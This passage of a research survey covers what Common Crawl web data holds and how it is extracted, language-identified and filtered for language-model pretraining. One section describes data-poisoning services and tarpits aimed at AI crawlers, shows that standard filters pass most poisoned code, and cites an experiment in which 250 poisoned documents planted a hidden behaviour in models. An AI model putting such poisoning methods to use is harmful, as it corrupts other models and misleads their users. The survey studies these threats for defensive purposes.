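| 5% or more | entertainment 8.1, politics 7.9, finance and business 7.5, sports and fitness 7.3, health 6.5, home and hobbies 5.9, education and jobs 5.5 | personal blog 22.9, product page 11.5, news article 9.0, comment section 8.3, content listing 7.9, nonfiction writing 6.6 |
| 3% to 5% | literature 4.9, social life 4.8, religion 4.8, science and technology 4.1, food and dining 3.6, travel 3.3, crime and law 3.1, games 3.0 | knowledge article 3.6, tutorial 3.6, organisation's news 3.4, listicle 3.1 |
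| 1% to 3% | transportation 2.7, software 2.7, industrial 1.7, adult 1.1; art and design, fashion and beauty, history, software development and hardware between 2.1 and 2.4 each | academic writing 2.7, audio transcript 2.5, spam and ads 2.2, structured data 2.1, creative writing 1.9, user review 1.9, organisation's "about" page 1.7, personal "about" page 1.1 |
| Under 1% | none | truncated 0.9, question-and-answer forum 0.8, customer support 0.8, legal notices 0.6, documentation 0.6, FAQ 0.4 |

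The topics are fairly evenly spread, with none above 8.1%, while the six largest formats make up two-thirds of the sample. Formats that people often associate with learning are small. Of the 200 billion tokens, about 5.4 billion are academic writing, 1.6 billion are question-and-answer forums and 1.2 billion are software documentation.

Topic and format are nearly independent. Wettig and colleagues measured the overlap between the two sets of labels at about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they match completely. Multiplying the share of a topic by the share of a format therefore gives an estimate of how common the combination is. Personal blogs about health would be 22.9% × 6.5%, or 1.5% of the sample, and academic writing about health 2.7% × 6.5%, or 0.18%. Researchers probably write about health more than the average blogger does, so the real gap is likely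 smaller. But a model trained on this sample would still get several times as much health text from blogs as from research papers.

Some boundaries between topics are a matter of convention. Wettig's definitions put gardening under home and hobbies and agriculture under industrial. A gardening club's page on tomato blight would therefore go under home and hobbies, while advice on the same disease for commercial growers would count as industrial. Mathematics is part of science and technology. The "truncated" format covers pages that stop at a paywall or login, and pages whose text mainly describes a video or a set of pictures.

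Conventions like these can make the results of two surveys seem to conflict. Parmar and colleagues ran classifiers over every snapshot available up to August 2023, more than 90, and found that finance, law and science were among the least common subjects. Finance and business is the third-largest topic in Wettig's sample. But Parmar's 27 subjects include finance and business as separate classes, while Wettig's single class also includes marketing, insurance, human resources and company announcements.

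The two surveys agree better on kinds of writing. Parmar and colleagues used 11 types and trained their classifier on 25,000 human-labelled pages. More than 65% of the pages were news articles, blogs, or websites that organisations and individuals write about themselves or their products. The pages contained little conversation, which the researchers suggest is one reason a model needs further training after pretraining before it can chat well.

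Spam and adult pages probably make up more of the raw crawl than the 2.2% and 1.1% that Wettig and colleagues measured after cleaning. Filters and deduplication had already removed about 88% of the original tokens, and spam often consists of repeated text. In *What's in the Box?* (2021), Luccioni and Viviano sampled 1% of a late 2020 snapshot with much less cleaning and classed about 2% of the English pages as sexually explicit. Different definitions could also explain some of the difference.

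### Personal data, leaked passwords and toxic text

Cleaning a corpus leaves most of its contact details in place. For *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar and colleagues searched ten corpora for strings that looked like email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses. After checking 100 matches of each type by hand and adjusting the totals for false matches, they estimated that C4 contained 7.6 million email addresses, 19.7 million phone numbers and 0.8 million IP addresses.

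That is about one phone number for every 19 documents. Many must belong to businesses that want calls, but a pattern search can't distinguish a plumber's office number from someone's home number that a stranger has posted on a forum. These counts also miss personal information with no fixed form, such as a description of a named person's illness.

Some pages also expose passwords and API keys, which are codes that let one program use another company's service. In 2025 Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, scanned the December 2024 snapshot, about 400 terabytes covering 2.67 billion pages. It found 11,908 passwords and keys that still worked. Because many sites repeat the same code on every page, these appeared on 2.76 million pages, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

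Truffle searched the raw captures, and many of the keys were in page code that extraction tools remove. Probably far fewer reach a model's training text. Truffle's main concern was that models would see many programs with keys written into them and learn to write programs the same way.

Estimates of how much text is toxic vary with the method. Luccioni and Viviano tried three ways of detecting hate speech on their sample, which flagged about 4% to 6% of the pages. Parmar and colleagues trained a classifier on 320,000 labelled comments to recognise obscenity, threats, insults and hatred of particular groups. They tested it on 500 documents rated by people, and it scored a toxic document above a harmless one about 83% of the time, compared with 85% for Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity detector.

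The classifier found the most toxicity in adult pages and online communities, which were mostly of low quality. It also gave high toxicity scores to "sensitive subjects", a class that consisted mostly of news articles on topics such as war and protests and had the third-highest share of high-quality pages. Removing everything the classifier flagged would discard good reporting along with the abuse, so the percentages from such detectors overstate how much text a developer would want to remove.

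### Machine-translated and AI-written text

Software was generating a good deal of web text before ChatGPT existed. Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from countries whose patent offices require a language other than English. The English versions were mostly machine translations. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson and colleagues collected 6.4 billion sentences that appear online in at least two languages. Of these, 57% appeared in three or more, and translation quality fell as the number of languages rose. The researchers concluded that most translations of sentences appearing in many languages were produced by machines.

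The 57% applies only to sentences with a translation somewhere on the web, so it is not the share of the whole web that is machine-translated. The problem is worst in languages with little text of their own. Thompson and colleagues found that machine translations make up a large part of everything online in some of these languages, so even the small Kannada and Bengali totals may overstate how much text their speakers have written.

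Visokay and colleagues made the newest estimate of AI-written text. From a sample of 5.1 million pages across 71 snapshots, they estimate that 24% of pages with enough text in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, with an uncertainty range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

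They could not simply count the pages that a detector flags, because detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of human pages that it flags by mistake, then

flagged share = p · s + (1 − p) · f

and therefore

p = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI pages and wrongly flags 3% of human ones. If 24% of pages were AI-written, it would flag 0.24 × 0.80 + 0.76 × 0.03 = 21.5% of all pages. Putting 21.5% into the second formula gives back 24%. But if the detector caught only 60% of AI pages, a flag rate of 21.5% would mean that 32% of pages were AI-written.

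Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version that combines two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars, and lets the error rates differ between languages and types of site. They estimated f mainly from snapshots made before 2022, when almost no page could have been AI-written, so nearly every flag was a mistake. They estimated s from four sets of texts of known origin. Binoculars caught only 15.1% of the AI text in languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages.

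The table gives their estimates for different groups of pages in August 2026.

| Group of pages | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Best-linked 0.001% of URL domains | 11.6% |
| Least-linked 90% of URL domains | 27.5% |

The differences remained among pages with similar language, length and type of site. The comparison is less certain for .edu and .gov because most pages elsewhere have no close match on those sites, so it relies on the model's predictions. The two least-linked tiers accounted for 79% of the growth since December 2021. Crawling poorly linked sites more deeply, as Ostendorff's simulations favour, might therefore find more good pages but would probably also collect more AI-written ones.

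Pew's estimate is much lower, with signs of AI authorship in about 10% of the English pages it analysed with Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues, who used Open Pangram and a second detector, estimated 33% for English-only pages. Pew did not correct for AI text that the detector misses. The two teams may also have classified human-written, AI-edited pages differently, and Visokay's team left out short pages. It isn't clear that these differences explain the threefold gap, so the evidence suggests that between a tenth and a third of English pages contain AI text.

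Both studies found it concentrated in the same places. In Pew's samples from early 2026, the rates were 9.4% for .com, 4.6% for .org and about 1% for .edu and .gov.

Visokay's figures imply that about 2% of pages contained AI text in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. A few pages might have, but much of that 2% is probably error that the correction did not remove. The sets of known texts used for both estimates also go out of date quickly. If newer models write in ways that the detectors catch less often, the true share is higher than estimated.

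Correcting a total is also easier than cleaning a corpus, because removing AI text requires a separate decision about each page. With the illustrative detector above, about one in ten flagged pages would be written by a person, and a fifth of the AI pages would stay in the corpus. Removal could also discard accurate and useful pages that people wrote with AI help, but Visokay and colleagues expect models trained on more and more of this text to write less like people and more like earlier models.

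### Pages built to waste or mislead crawlers

Some website owners who object to AI companies taking their text serve decoy pages to crawlers. A tarpit generates an endless maze of linked pages to waste a crawler's time. A data-poisoning service returns normal-looking text and code with deliberate errors, intended to end up in a model's training data.

Zhang and colleagues investigated whether decoy pages reach training data. They collected addresses that Reddit users had said served such pages and narrowed the list to eight. They then downloaded everything Common Crawl had stored from those addresses between January and June 2026 and checked each page's content.

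| Source of the pages | Captures | Different documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning service | 14 | 14 |
| A maze made with the tarpit Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| A tarpit that a blogger built | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The six snapshots together hold roughly 12 billion captures, of which about one in 17 million is a known decoy. The true number of decoys is certainly higher, since the study covered only addresses disclosed on Reddit. Common Crawl also stored 4,353 different documents from two sites run by the developer of another tarpit, Iocaine. The table leaves these out because no Reddit post mentioned the sites. The five addresses without decoy pages lacked them for various reasons. For example, one blocked AI crawlers and another sent them only error messages.

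Few of these pages seem to get through filtering. FineWeb includes snapshots up to June 2025, and by then the archive held pages from only one of the three sources, the Nepenthes maze, with 53 captured. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two snapshots that held 36 of those pages, and found one page from the maze. It is nonsense that looks grammatical, and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. When the researchers ran the archived maze pages through their own copy of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% survived. At that rate, about one of the 34 maze pages in the snapshot where they found it would be expected to survive.

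Poison Fountain's output is harder to filter out because it reads like ordinary technical writing. Three annotators checked 164 code samples and 158 text samples for false facts, broken logic and calls to functions that don't exist or don't work as written. They found at least one such fault in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples.

The researchers then ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters used on the training data for StarCoder2, a model for writing programs. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the audited samples that passed, 65.2% were faulty, almost the same proportion as before filtering. The filters check the form of a file, and 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code was valid in form. A filter would have to run a program or work out its purpose to detect that it does the opposite of what it should.

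This tested what would happen if the code reached GitHub. StarCoder2's training data comes from code repositories, and the study did not search them for Poison Fountain's code. However, a separate tool exists for uploading such code to GitHub.

C4's filters passed 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, FineWeb's passed 13.0% and DCLM's passed 0.1%. Most of the rejections came from a single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter. That rule rejected genuine software documentation even more often. None of the filters rejected the text for its errors. Classifiers that score quality did no better. DCLM's classifier, used alone, rated 42.6% of the poisoned text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of genuine English pages from the raw crawl.

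Using a stronger model to check the facts does not yet solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as the annotators. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human verdicts, while the annotators scored 0.92 against each other.

The researchers did not train a model on these pages, so their effect is unknown. They cite an earlier experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The archive contains more than twice that many, 564. But the experiment used documents designed to teach one specific response, whereas the faults in Poison Fountain's output are scattered errors about many subjects, which would have to compete with a much larger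 amount of correct text.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers also consider where a page came from, since public posts had named all three sources of decoys. A blocklist would have removed every page in the table, but it would not catch decoys that a site owner serves from an ordinary address without telling anyone.

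## Extracting the text and identifying its language

Common Crawl stores pages as HTML, but language models train on plain text. Developers therefore run an extractor, a program that takes the main text from a page's HTML and leaves out menus, adverts and footers. They then run a language detector to decide which text goes into, say, an English corpus. Mistakes at either step affect all later steps.

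### What an extractor has to separate

A shortened version of the gardening club's page might look like this:

```html
<nav><a>Home</a> <a>Vegetables</a> <a>Tomatoes</a> <a>Diseases</a></nav>
<h1>Blight again</h1>
<p>Cut off the spotted leaves as soon as you see them, because
   the disease spreads fast in wet weather.</p>
<table>
  <tr><th>Variety</th><th>Lost in 2024</th><th>Lost in 2025</th></tr>
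  <tr><td>Moneymaker</td><td>12</td><td>5</td></tr>
  <tr><td>Crimson Crush</td><td>1</td><td>0</td></tr>
</table>
<div><p>Same here in Leeds.</p></div>
<div>Ten per cent off copper spray this week!</div>
<footer>Accept cookies | Privacy | Contact</footer>
```

A person would keep the heading, the advice, the table and probably the member's comment. A program can recognise the menu and the footer by their tags, but the comment and the advert have the same tag, so it has to tell them apart by their text or position.

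An extractor that keeps too much leaves the menu and the cookie notice in the text. They appear on every page of the site, so a model would train on them repeatedly, and on a page this short, a later filter might drop the advice along with them. An extractor that keeps too little might lose the table, the only part that shows which variety survived. It can also lose just the gaps between the table's cells, so that Moneymaker appears to have lost 125 plants.

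*ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples of errors by resiliparse, a widely used extractor. Resiliparse returned a list of trending headlines instead of the article from a news page about climate change and water in Africa. It returned "USA200222522528" from a table about a business jet, joining the country of origin, the year of the first flight, the number built, the number in service, the crew and the start of the passenger range.

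### How the common tools decide

Most open corpora rely on one of three free tools that follow hand-written rules. jusText cuts the page into blocks and labels each one as main text or boilerplate, meaning menus, notices and other text that sites repeat. It bases the label on the block's length, its link density (the share of its characters that are inside links) and its share of stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". The club's menu has a link density of 100% and no stopwords, so jusText would drop it. The advice has no links and several stopwords, so jusText would probably keep it. jusText tends to lose tables because cells such as "12" contain no stopwords.

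Trafilatura aims to keep more kinds of content, including lists, tables and comments, and can fall back on other extractors such as jusText. Resiliparse, written in C++ for speed, applies simple tests to tags and text patterns. RefinedWeb and FineWeb used trafilatura, DCLM used resiliparse, and Nvidia chose jusText for Nemotron-CC because it left more tokens than trafilatura after quality filtering.

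Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, compared two of the tools on 10,000 WARC files, a tenth of the December 2025 snapshot. They trained a 530-million-parameter model on 10.6 billion tokens of each tool's output, before any quality filtering.

| Tool | Running time | English tokens | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 6.6 hours | 54.6 billion | 40.9 |
| Trafilatura | 47.3 hours | 35.5 billion | 43.3 |

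Trafilatura's text was better per token, but Trafilatura produced a third less of it and took seven times as long. BluBridge, the company behind the study, was promoting its own extractor, which ran faster than resiliparse and scored 0.3 points higher, a gap small enough to be chance.

Common Crawl's WET files contain text already extracted from web pages, which saves developers that work, and the makers of C4 and RedPajama used them. But WET files retain much more boilerplate than text from dedicated extractors. According to *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), the DCLM team found that switching from WET text to either trafilatura or resiliparse raised a model's MMLU score by at least 2.5 points.

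### Running all three tools on the same pages

Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of extraction tool matters in *Beyond a Single Extractor*. They extracted the raw pages behind DCLM separately with each of the three tools, then put each version through DCLM's filters and deduplication, including a quality classifier set to keep the best-scoring 11% of pages. They also made a combined version containing one copy of every page that survived in at least one of the three. The table shows average scores over 22 benchmarks for models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens.

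| Extraction | Tokens left after filtering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 193 billion | 42.6 |
| Trafilatura | 135 billion | 41.9 |
| jusText | 124 billion | 41.2 |
| Combined, preferring resiliparse's copy | 283 billion | 43.1 |
| Combined, choosing copies at random | 273 billion | 41.3 |

The score differences are probably mostly noise. When the researchers trained smaller models three times each, resiliparse averaged 28.3 and trafilatura 28.6, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0. Yu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they applied the same filtering rules to the output of four extractors. Scores spanned 1.9 points for a model with 400 million parameters, but only 0.3 points for one with 1.4 billion. Later filters seem to hide much of the difference that Gowtham's team measured straight after extraction.

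However, the surviving pages differed greatly between tools, and 61% of them passed the filters with only one tool's text. The filters run on the extracted text, so a good article can fail because a tool left a menu in it or cut it too short. Some of the differences depend on site layout. On about a quarter of the URL domains with at least 50 surviving pages, one tool accounted for at least 60% of those pages.

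Combining the versions therefore recovers good pages that any single tool would lose. In a larger run, the researchers relaxed the classifier's cut-off to 15% for trafilatura and jusText. The combined corpus had 662 billion tokens, 71% more than the 386 billion from resiliparse alone. The average score barely changed (47.6 against 47.4), though the MMLU score fell from 52.9 to 50.8. Relaxing the cut-off to 18% for resiliparse alone gave almost as many tokens, 650 billion, but the MMLU score fell further, to 47.4. So the extra pages from the other tools seem better than the next-best pages from resiliparse.

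Some of the extra text was repeated, because different tools can save different copies of the same article. A second round of deduplication removed 7 to 8% of the combined tokens, which still left up to 58% more tokens than resiliparse alone.

The extra text helps most when a developer is short of text. Li and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on text from a quarter of the raw pages. The model trained on the resiliparse text went through it 15 times and scored 30.8, while the model trained on the combined text went through it 8.7 times and scored 33.5. With all the raw pages available, the resiliparse text gave a score of 33.9 and the combined text gave 33.8.

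### Tables, code and mathematics

General benchmarks contain few tables and little code, so they can fail to show how an extractor handles either. Li and colleagues therefore selected pages with real data tables and pages with real code, and ran all three tools on each set.

Researchers trained models on a mix of 80% ordinary web text and 20% pages with tables, then tested them on WikiTableQuestions, which contains questions about Wikipedia tables. For code, they took a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters and used pages with code for a quarter of its last 200 billion training tokens. They tested it in five programming languages on HumanEval, which asks a model to complete short programs.

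| Tool | What happens to tables | Table questions | What happens to code | Code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | spaces between cells, with some columns run together | 11.9 | mostly intact | 25.0 |
| Trafilatura | Markdown format, with some cells missing | 3.7 | line breaks and indentation often lost | 24.0 |
| jusText | usually removed | 1.6 | often removed | 21.4 |
| No such pages added | | 1.1 | | 22.5 |

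Resiliparse's advantage on tables held even when the test tables were in Markdown, the format trafilatura produces. The researchers think that missing cells or differences in the surrounding text may matter as well as the format. They also added resiliparse's table pages to the last stage of an existing DCLM model's training, and its score on table questions rose from 5.0 to 22.4. Llama 3, a similar-sized model from Meta, scored 29.3. The DCLM model's MMLU score fell by one point.

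The results for code are less clear. Adding jusText's version of the code pages gave worse results than adding ordinary web text. Resiliparse did slightly better than trafilatura, and the researchers suggest this is because it keeps indentation. But trafilatura's model did better on Python (28.0 against 26.7), where indentation matters most because it is part of the grammar. When the researchers trained models from scratch, none of the three versions did better than leaving the code pages out.

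Formulas are hard to extract because web pages often store them in LaTeX, a typesetting language, which a script such as MathJax draws in the reader's browser. Extractors may leave the raw commands in the text or drop the formula. OpenWebMath and InfiMM-WebMath therefore each modified resiliparse. For Nemotron-CC-Math, Nvidia's researchers opened the pages in Lynx, a text-only browser, and cleaned up the result with a language model.

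The choice of extractor can change the balance of domains in a corpus. From the pages with tables, jusText produced 21 billion tokens and resiliparse produced 62 billion, about three times as many. From ordinary pages, after DCLM's filters, resiliparse produced only about 1.5 times as many. A corpus built with jusText therefore probably has a smaller share of technical and statistical text than one built with resiliparse.

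### Extraction by a trained model

A language model can often distinguish an article from an advert, but running one on billions of pages takes a lot of compute. *news-crawler-LM* (2026) addresses this for news sites with a small model fine-tuned to turn a page's HTML into clean text. Writing out the whole article is still slow, and a model that generates text freely can add or change words.

Ma and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory avoid both problems with a tool called MinerU-HTML. It removes code that only affects a page's appearance, splits the rest into numbered blocks and shortens the long ones. A 0.6-billion-parameter model then labels each block "main" or "other", and the software prevents it from outputting anything else. The tool copies the "main" blocks from the original page, so it cannot invent text.

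To save money, the tool groups pages built from the same template, such as all the recipes on a cooking site. The model labels one page from each group, and the tool turns those labels into rules for the rest. The researchers found about 1.2 billion groups in 300 billion Common Crawl pages, so the model has to read only 0.4% of the pages.

The researchers tested MinerU-HTML on 7,887 pages whose main text people had marked. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tool's output matches the marked text exactly.

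| Content | MinerU-HTML | Trafilatura |
|---|---|---|
| All main text | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Code blocks | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Formulas | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The effect on trained models was much smaller. Ma's team extracted the same pages with both tools, applied the same filters and trained a model on 62 billion tokens from each. The average score on 13 benchmarks was 50.8 with MinerU-HTML and 49.7 with trafilatura. The team built the extraction test themselves, and agreement with human markings is an uncertain guide to how useful the text is for training. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rated trafilatura well above jusText, but Nvidia later found that the two led to similar models.

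ReScraper, from Yu's team at Carnegie Mellon University, combines extraction and cleaning in one model, also with 0.6 billion parameters. ReScraper first turns a page into plain text with numbered lines, including menus and adverts. The model then lists the lines to drop and chooses one of four operations for the rest. For the gardening club's page, it might drop the menu, the advert and the footer. If the advert were a sentence in the middle of the advice, the model could edit it out.

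The researchers trained ReScraper to copy the outputs of three other models. Dripper, an extraction model, determined which lines to drop. Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, determined which pages to keep, edit or delete. RePro, a rewriting model, supplied new versions of deleted pages that a separate classifier had rated as having some educational value. Rewriting also makes it possible to use pages that score badly on quality. The table shows how much the average score of a model with 1.4 billion parameters fell when the researchers switched off each operation.

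| Operation | What ReScraper does | Fall in score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract (every page) | drops lines that are not main text | 16.6% |
| Delete | discards the page | 8.8% |
| Rewrite | replaces the page with a new version | 7.8% |
| Edit | removes further lines or phrases | 2.4% |
| Keep | leaves the extracted text as it is | not tested |

Yu and colleagues compared ReScraper with three sets of filtering rules and three systems that clean text with language models, all starting from resiliparse's output. Every method worked on the same 18 million English pages. Scores range from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfect answers).

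| Size of trained model | ReScraper | Best alternative | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 15.3 | 14.7 (FineWeb's rules) | 4.7% |
| 1.4 billion | 27.3 | 26.2 (UltraX, an editing model) | 4.6% |
| 2.8 billion | 31.8 | 30.7 (DataOrchestra, a team of models) | 3.8% |

The gains are 0.7 to 1.2 points in absolute terms. The researchers trained five models of the smallest size on ReScraper's text and five on UltraX's, and every ReScraper model scored higher than every UltraX one. They did not repeat the runs for FineWeb's rules, which came closer to ReScraper's scores. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.4 points, so chance could explain part of the 0.7-point gap.

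ReScraper took 494 GPU-hours to process the 18 million pages, about a third of what Dripper took for extraction alone. At that rate, the 252.6 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers started with would take about 7 million GPU-hours. Grouping pages by template would reduce the GPU time needed for extraction, but each page would still need a separate decision to keep, edit, delete or rewrite it.

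*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) takes a similar approach on a much larger scale. A large language model receives a page's HTML and a written description of useful training data, then either turns the page into training text or discards it. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method yielded 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Most of the gap with DCLM is probably due to its strict quality cut-off. Models with 157 million to 2.9 billion parameters had up to 12.9% lower bits per byte when trained on the new text than when trained on either DCLM or Nemotron-CC.

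Running a large model on every page would cost too much, so Liang trained a cascade of three small models to imitate it. The cascade made the same decision as the large model to keep or discard a page 94.6% of the time. Its text lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1% for the two larger models, so the cascade did better than the original. Liang used it to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens, almost three times the size of Olmo 3's training mix.

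### Identifying the language

Developers usually check the language again after extraction, because Common Crawl bases its language labels on the whole page, including menus and notices. Many use fastText, an open-source text classifier from Facebook, with a ready-made model that recognises 176 languages.

During training, fastText learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and for many short runs of letters, such as the "sch" common in German. To classify a text, it averages the vectors of everything in it. It compares the average, x, with a vector w for each language and turns the results into confidence scores that add up to 1:

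confidence in language L = exp(w_L · x) ÷ the sum of exp(w_k · x) over all languages k

With a threshold of 0.5, a developer keeps a page as English only if the detector assigns English at least half of its total confidence. Gowtham and colleagues use a stricter threshold of 0.65 and put the remaining pages in a multilingual collection instead of discarding them. Li and colleagues lowered theirs to 0.25 for pages with code, which doesn't look much like English. At that threshold, a page can count as English even when the detector assigns more confidence to another language.

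Mixed pages are hard for fastText because it averages over the whole text. Suppose that for a text entirely in English, w · x is 8 higher for English than for Polish, and that for a text entirely in Polish it is 6 higher for Polish. The result for a mixed page is the weighted average. If no other language is a serious candidate, the detector would give these scores:

| Share of the page in English | Confidence in English | Result at 0.5 | Result at 0.65 |
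|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.73 | English | English |
| 45% | 0.57 | English | neither |
| 40% | 0.40 | Polish | neither |
| 30% | 0.14 | Polish | Polish |

At the lower threshold, a page that is mostly Polish can end up in the English corpus, while at the higher one some mixed pages end up in neither corpus. Poor extraction can also cause errors, since an English cookie notice left on a short Polish page could change the result. Short texts are unreliable even when extracted cleanly, because a brand or place name can decide the language when there are few words to average.

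A high score also doesn't guarantee that a page is worth reading, as the nonsense page from the Nepenthes maze shows.

Identification errors affect rare languages most. Like Common Crawl's detector, fastText doesn't cover hundreds of the languages on the web, and it can only assign their pages to some other language. Even when a language is covered, most of the pages assigned to it can be in other languages. Suppose a language accounts for 0.01% of a snapshot of 2.2 billion pages, or 220,000 pages, and the detector recognises 95% of them but wrongly assigns one in a thousand of all other pages to the language. The developer would get 209,000 correct pages and 2.2 million wrong ones, so only about 9% of the collection would be in the right language. For 90% of it to be correct, the detector could mislabel no more than about one page in 95,000. An error rate of one in a thousand would hardly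 matter for English, which has hundreds of millions of pages in each snapshot.

The choice of extractor also affects the balance of languages. jusText needs a stopword list for each language, so it works badly for languages without a good one. In Gowtham's comparison, trafilatura kept 65% as many English tokens as resiliparse, but only about half as many across all languages. A developer who chose trafilatura for its better English text would therefore lose a larger share of the text in other languages than in English.

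## Rule-based filters and the removal of duplicates

After extraction, a corpus still contains error messages, keyword lists, garbled characters and many copies of the same pages. Developers remove most of this with methods that need little compute before running larger models on the text. Rule-based filters drop documents that fail a fixed test on surface features, such as word count. Deduplication then leaves one copy of each text.

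### The common rules

Most rule sets derive from those used for two corpora, Google's C4 and DeepMind's web collection for Gopher. C4's rules mostly worked on single lines. They deleted lines that mentioned JavaScript or a cookie policy and lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, which removed menus and headings. They also dropped whole pages that contained a curly bracket (a sign of leftover program code), the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or any word on a list of banned words.

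Gopher's rules test whole documents. The limits below are those that Gowtham and colleagues list in *FLUX*.

| Feature of the document | Limit | Fault that the rule targets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 50 to 100,000 | stubs and enormous data dumps |
| Average word length | 3 to 10 characters | words broken apart or run together |
| Hash signs and ellipses | at most 0.1 per word | strings of hashtags, cut-off previews |
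| Lines that are bullet points | at most 90% | menus and product lists |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | at most 30% | lists of article previews |
| Words that contain a letter | at least 80% | number tables, garbled text |
| Stopwords | at least 2 | keyword lists |
| Repeated lines | at most 30% of lines and 20% of characters | boilerplate |
| Most frequent two-word phrase | at most 20% of characters | spam that repeats a search term |
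| Repeated runs of five words | at most 15% of characters | text generated from a template |

RefinedWeb combined rules like Gopher's with a blocklist of sites and heavier deduplication. Hugging Face started from part of that method when it built FineWeb.

Gowtham and colleagues counted what each rule removed from 10,000 WARC files of the March 2025 snapshot. The repetition rules removed 19.4 billion tokens and the other Gopher rules 5.8 billion. The 50-word minimum rejected the most pages of any rule, 9.0 million, but those pages averaged only 52 tokens. The 100,000-word maximum rejected 5,969 pages, which averaged about 297,000 tokens.

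In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested C4's rules by training small models on text filtered in different ways. The punctuation rule improved the HellaSwag score more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The remaining rules together did better than the punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7%. FineWeb therefore uses C4's line and page rules without the punctuation rule.

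To find new rules, Penedo and colleagues compared a high-quality and a low-quality collection of pages on more than 50 statistics and looked for values that were much more common in the low-quality one. They tested 16 candidate rules and kept three for FineWeb. These remove a document if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about one point.

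### One threshold for every subject

Good pages can fail these rules because of their subject. The shortened version of the gardening club's page, with its heading, advice, table and one comment, has 39 words, so it would fail Gopher's 50-word minimum. The table alone has 14 words, of which only 8 (57%) contain a letter, below the required 80%. A page of worked arithmetic would do worse, since nothing in "3 + 4 = 7" contains a letter.

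Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan measured the effect of standard filtering rules on 39.1 billion documents while building CuraWeb, a corpus of 2 trillion English tokens released in July 2026. The rules kept 32.6% of the documents. The researchers then used a language model and human reviewers to check samples of what each rule removed, and changed the rules that discarded too much good text.

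| Rule | Standard limit | CuraWeb's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of words | 50 | 25 |
| Maximum hash signs and ellipses per word | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Minimum share of letters | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Limits on bullet points, ellipsis lines, median word length, text length and one further word count | applied | none |

The revised rules kept 87.3% of the documents. On the researchers' samples, about 90% of the removals were correct, and the rules kept 90 to 95% of the high-quality documents.

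The contrast between 32.6% and 87.3% may overstate the harm done by Gopher's rules. Gowtham and colleagues apply the 80% limit to words, while Li and colleagues describe it as a limit on the share of characters that are letters, which would be a much harsher test. The gardening club's sentence, "Cut off the spotted leaves as soon as you see them, because the disease spreads fast in wet weather", has 100 characters including spaces and the final full stop. Exactly 80 are letters, so this ordinary sentence would fail with one more comma. By the counts in *FLUX*, Gopher's rules removed about 35% of the English pages that reached them, roughly half the share removed by CuraWeb's version of the standard rules. The two sets of pages also differed, because the CuraWeb researchers had already removed identical copies.

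The CuraWeb team let technical pages skip the rule-based filters. A small model with 300 million parameters first labels each document by subject, and those labeled as mathematics, science or code go straight to a second stage, which keeps or removes them based on the same model's scores for qualities such as coherence and completeness. Usually, rules that take little compute run first and reduce the number of documents that a model has to read, but the CuraWeb team had to run its model on all 39.1 billion documents.

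### From 184.9 billion documents to 6.4 billion

The table follows CuraWeb's documents, which came from snapshots between 2013 and 2024, through the whole process.

| Stage | Documents left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 184.9 billion | |
| Removing identical copies | 41.4 billion | 22.4% |
| Blocklist of spam and adult sites | 39.1 billion | 94.5% |
| Rule-based filters | 34.2 billion | 87.3% |
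| Quality scores from the small model | 23.3 billion | 68.1% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 7.97 billion | 34.2% |
| Removing pages with nearly the same meaning | 6.42 billion | 80.6% |

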